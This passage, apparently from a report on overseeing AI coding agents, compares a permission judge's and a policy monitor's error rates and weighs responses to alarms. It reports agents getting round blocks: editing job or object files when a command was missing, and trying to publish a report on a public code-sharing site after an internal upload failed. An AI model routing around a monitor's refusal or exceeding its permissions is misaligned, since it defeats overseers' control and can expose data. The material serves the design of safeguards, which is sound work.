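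The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The judge allowed 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. It allowed so many unsafe actions partly because it never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, with much the same effect. Among the actions the judge did check, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

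These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases close to the boundary and tested the judge before Anthropic's later improvements. If 19.8% of safe actions were wrongly blocked and the errors were independent, two-thirds of tasks with five safe actions would have at least one wrong block. The error rate also depended strongly on the task. The judge was more cautious when the stakes were higher, wrongly blocking 9.2% of safe actions in low-impact settings and 34.8% in high-impact ones.

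In real use, the judge seems to prevent serious harm better than people who click through approval prompts. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the judge. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their work.

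A policy monitor can also block legitimate work. When Hossain and colleagues used theirs to block actions, the number of attacked runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, but the number of harmless tasks it completed also fell, from 104 to 100. When some of the records were missing, the agent completed only 92 harmless tasks, because the monitor blocked anything it couldn't trace. A company with incomplete logs should expect similar losses, or send the untraceable cases to a person.

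### Choosing a response

A company doesn't have to revoke an agent's access every time a check fails. It can start with something cheaper.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | An analyst loses a few minutes | The agent carries on until somebody reads the log |
| Narrow the permissions | The agent keeps testing but can't release | The attacker can still misuse what is left |
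| Pause the task | Work waits, perhaps until morning | Damage stops, and the evidence stays in place |
| Revoke access | The task ends, possibly half finished, and the developer may lose access too | Damage stops once the revocation arrives |

The strength of the first response should depend on how many alarms are false. With one compromised session in 10,000 and the check described above, there are about 111 false alarms for every real one. If a pause costs $30 in delay and staff time, pausing at every alarm makes sense only if it prevents more than about $3,300 of harm in the one real case. If a wrong revocation costs $1,000 to repair, revoking at every alarm has to prevent more than about $111,000 of harm. That threshold falls to about $1,200 if a second, independent check agrees with the first. The first response should therefore be reversible and allow time to gather different evidence.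 The exception is an action that nobody can undo, such as a release to customers, which the enforcement point should hold until the second check is complete.

Refusing one action is often the mildest way to intervene. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's judge wrongly refuses an action, the agent usually only has to retry once. But the agent's next approach may be worse. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the judge had to block that as well. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described refusing several requests, watching the agent continue another way, and being unable to tell whether it still respected the limit.

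Repeated refusals are more disruptive when Claude Code is running unattended. After three in a row, it can't call in the user, so it ends the process. If mistakes were independent, three in a row would almost never happen at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, but at the 31.9% that Ji and colleagues measured, any three consecutive safe actions would have about a 3% chance of ending the run. The real chance is probably higher, because an agent that retries a wrongly refused request is likely to be refused again.

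The disruption caused by stopping an agent also depends on when it happens. If the coding agent is stopped after renaming a function in six of ten files on a scratch branch, the tests will fail until somebody finishes the renaming, but no customer will notice. During a release, the agent might first change the layout of the customer database and then install the code that uses the new layout. If the company revokes access between those two steps, customers are left with old code that can't read the new database, and the agent no longer has permission to finish the release or undo the change.

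The developer can prepare for a check failing mid-task by marking points where the task can safely stop and by writing the steps for undoing each stage before that stage begins. A separate program should hold the permission to carry out those steps, because a hijacked agent could otherwise claim to be halfway through something important whenever a check fails.
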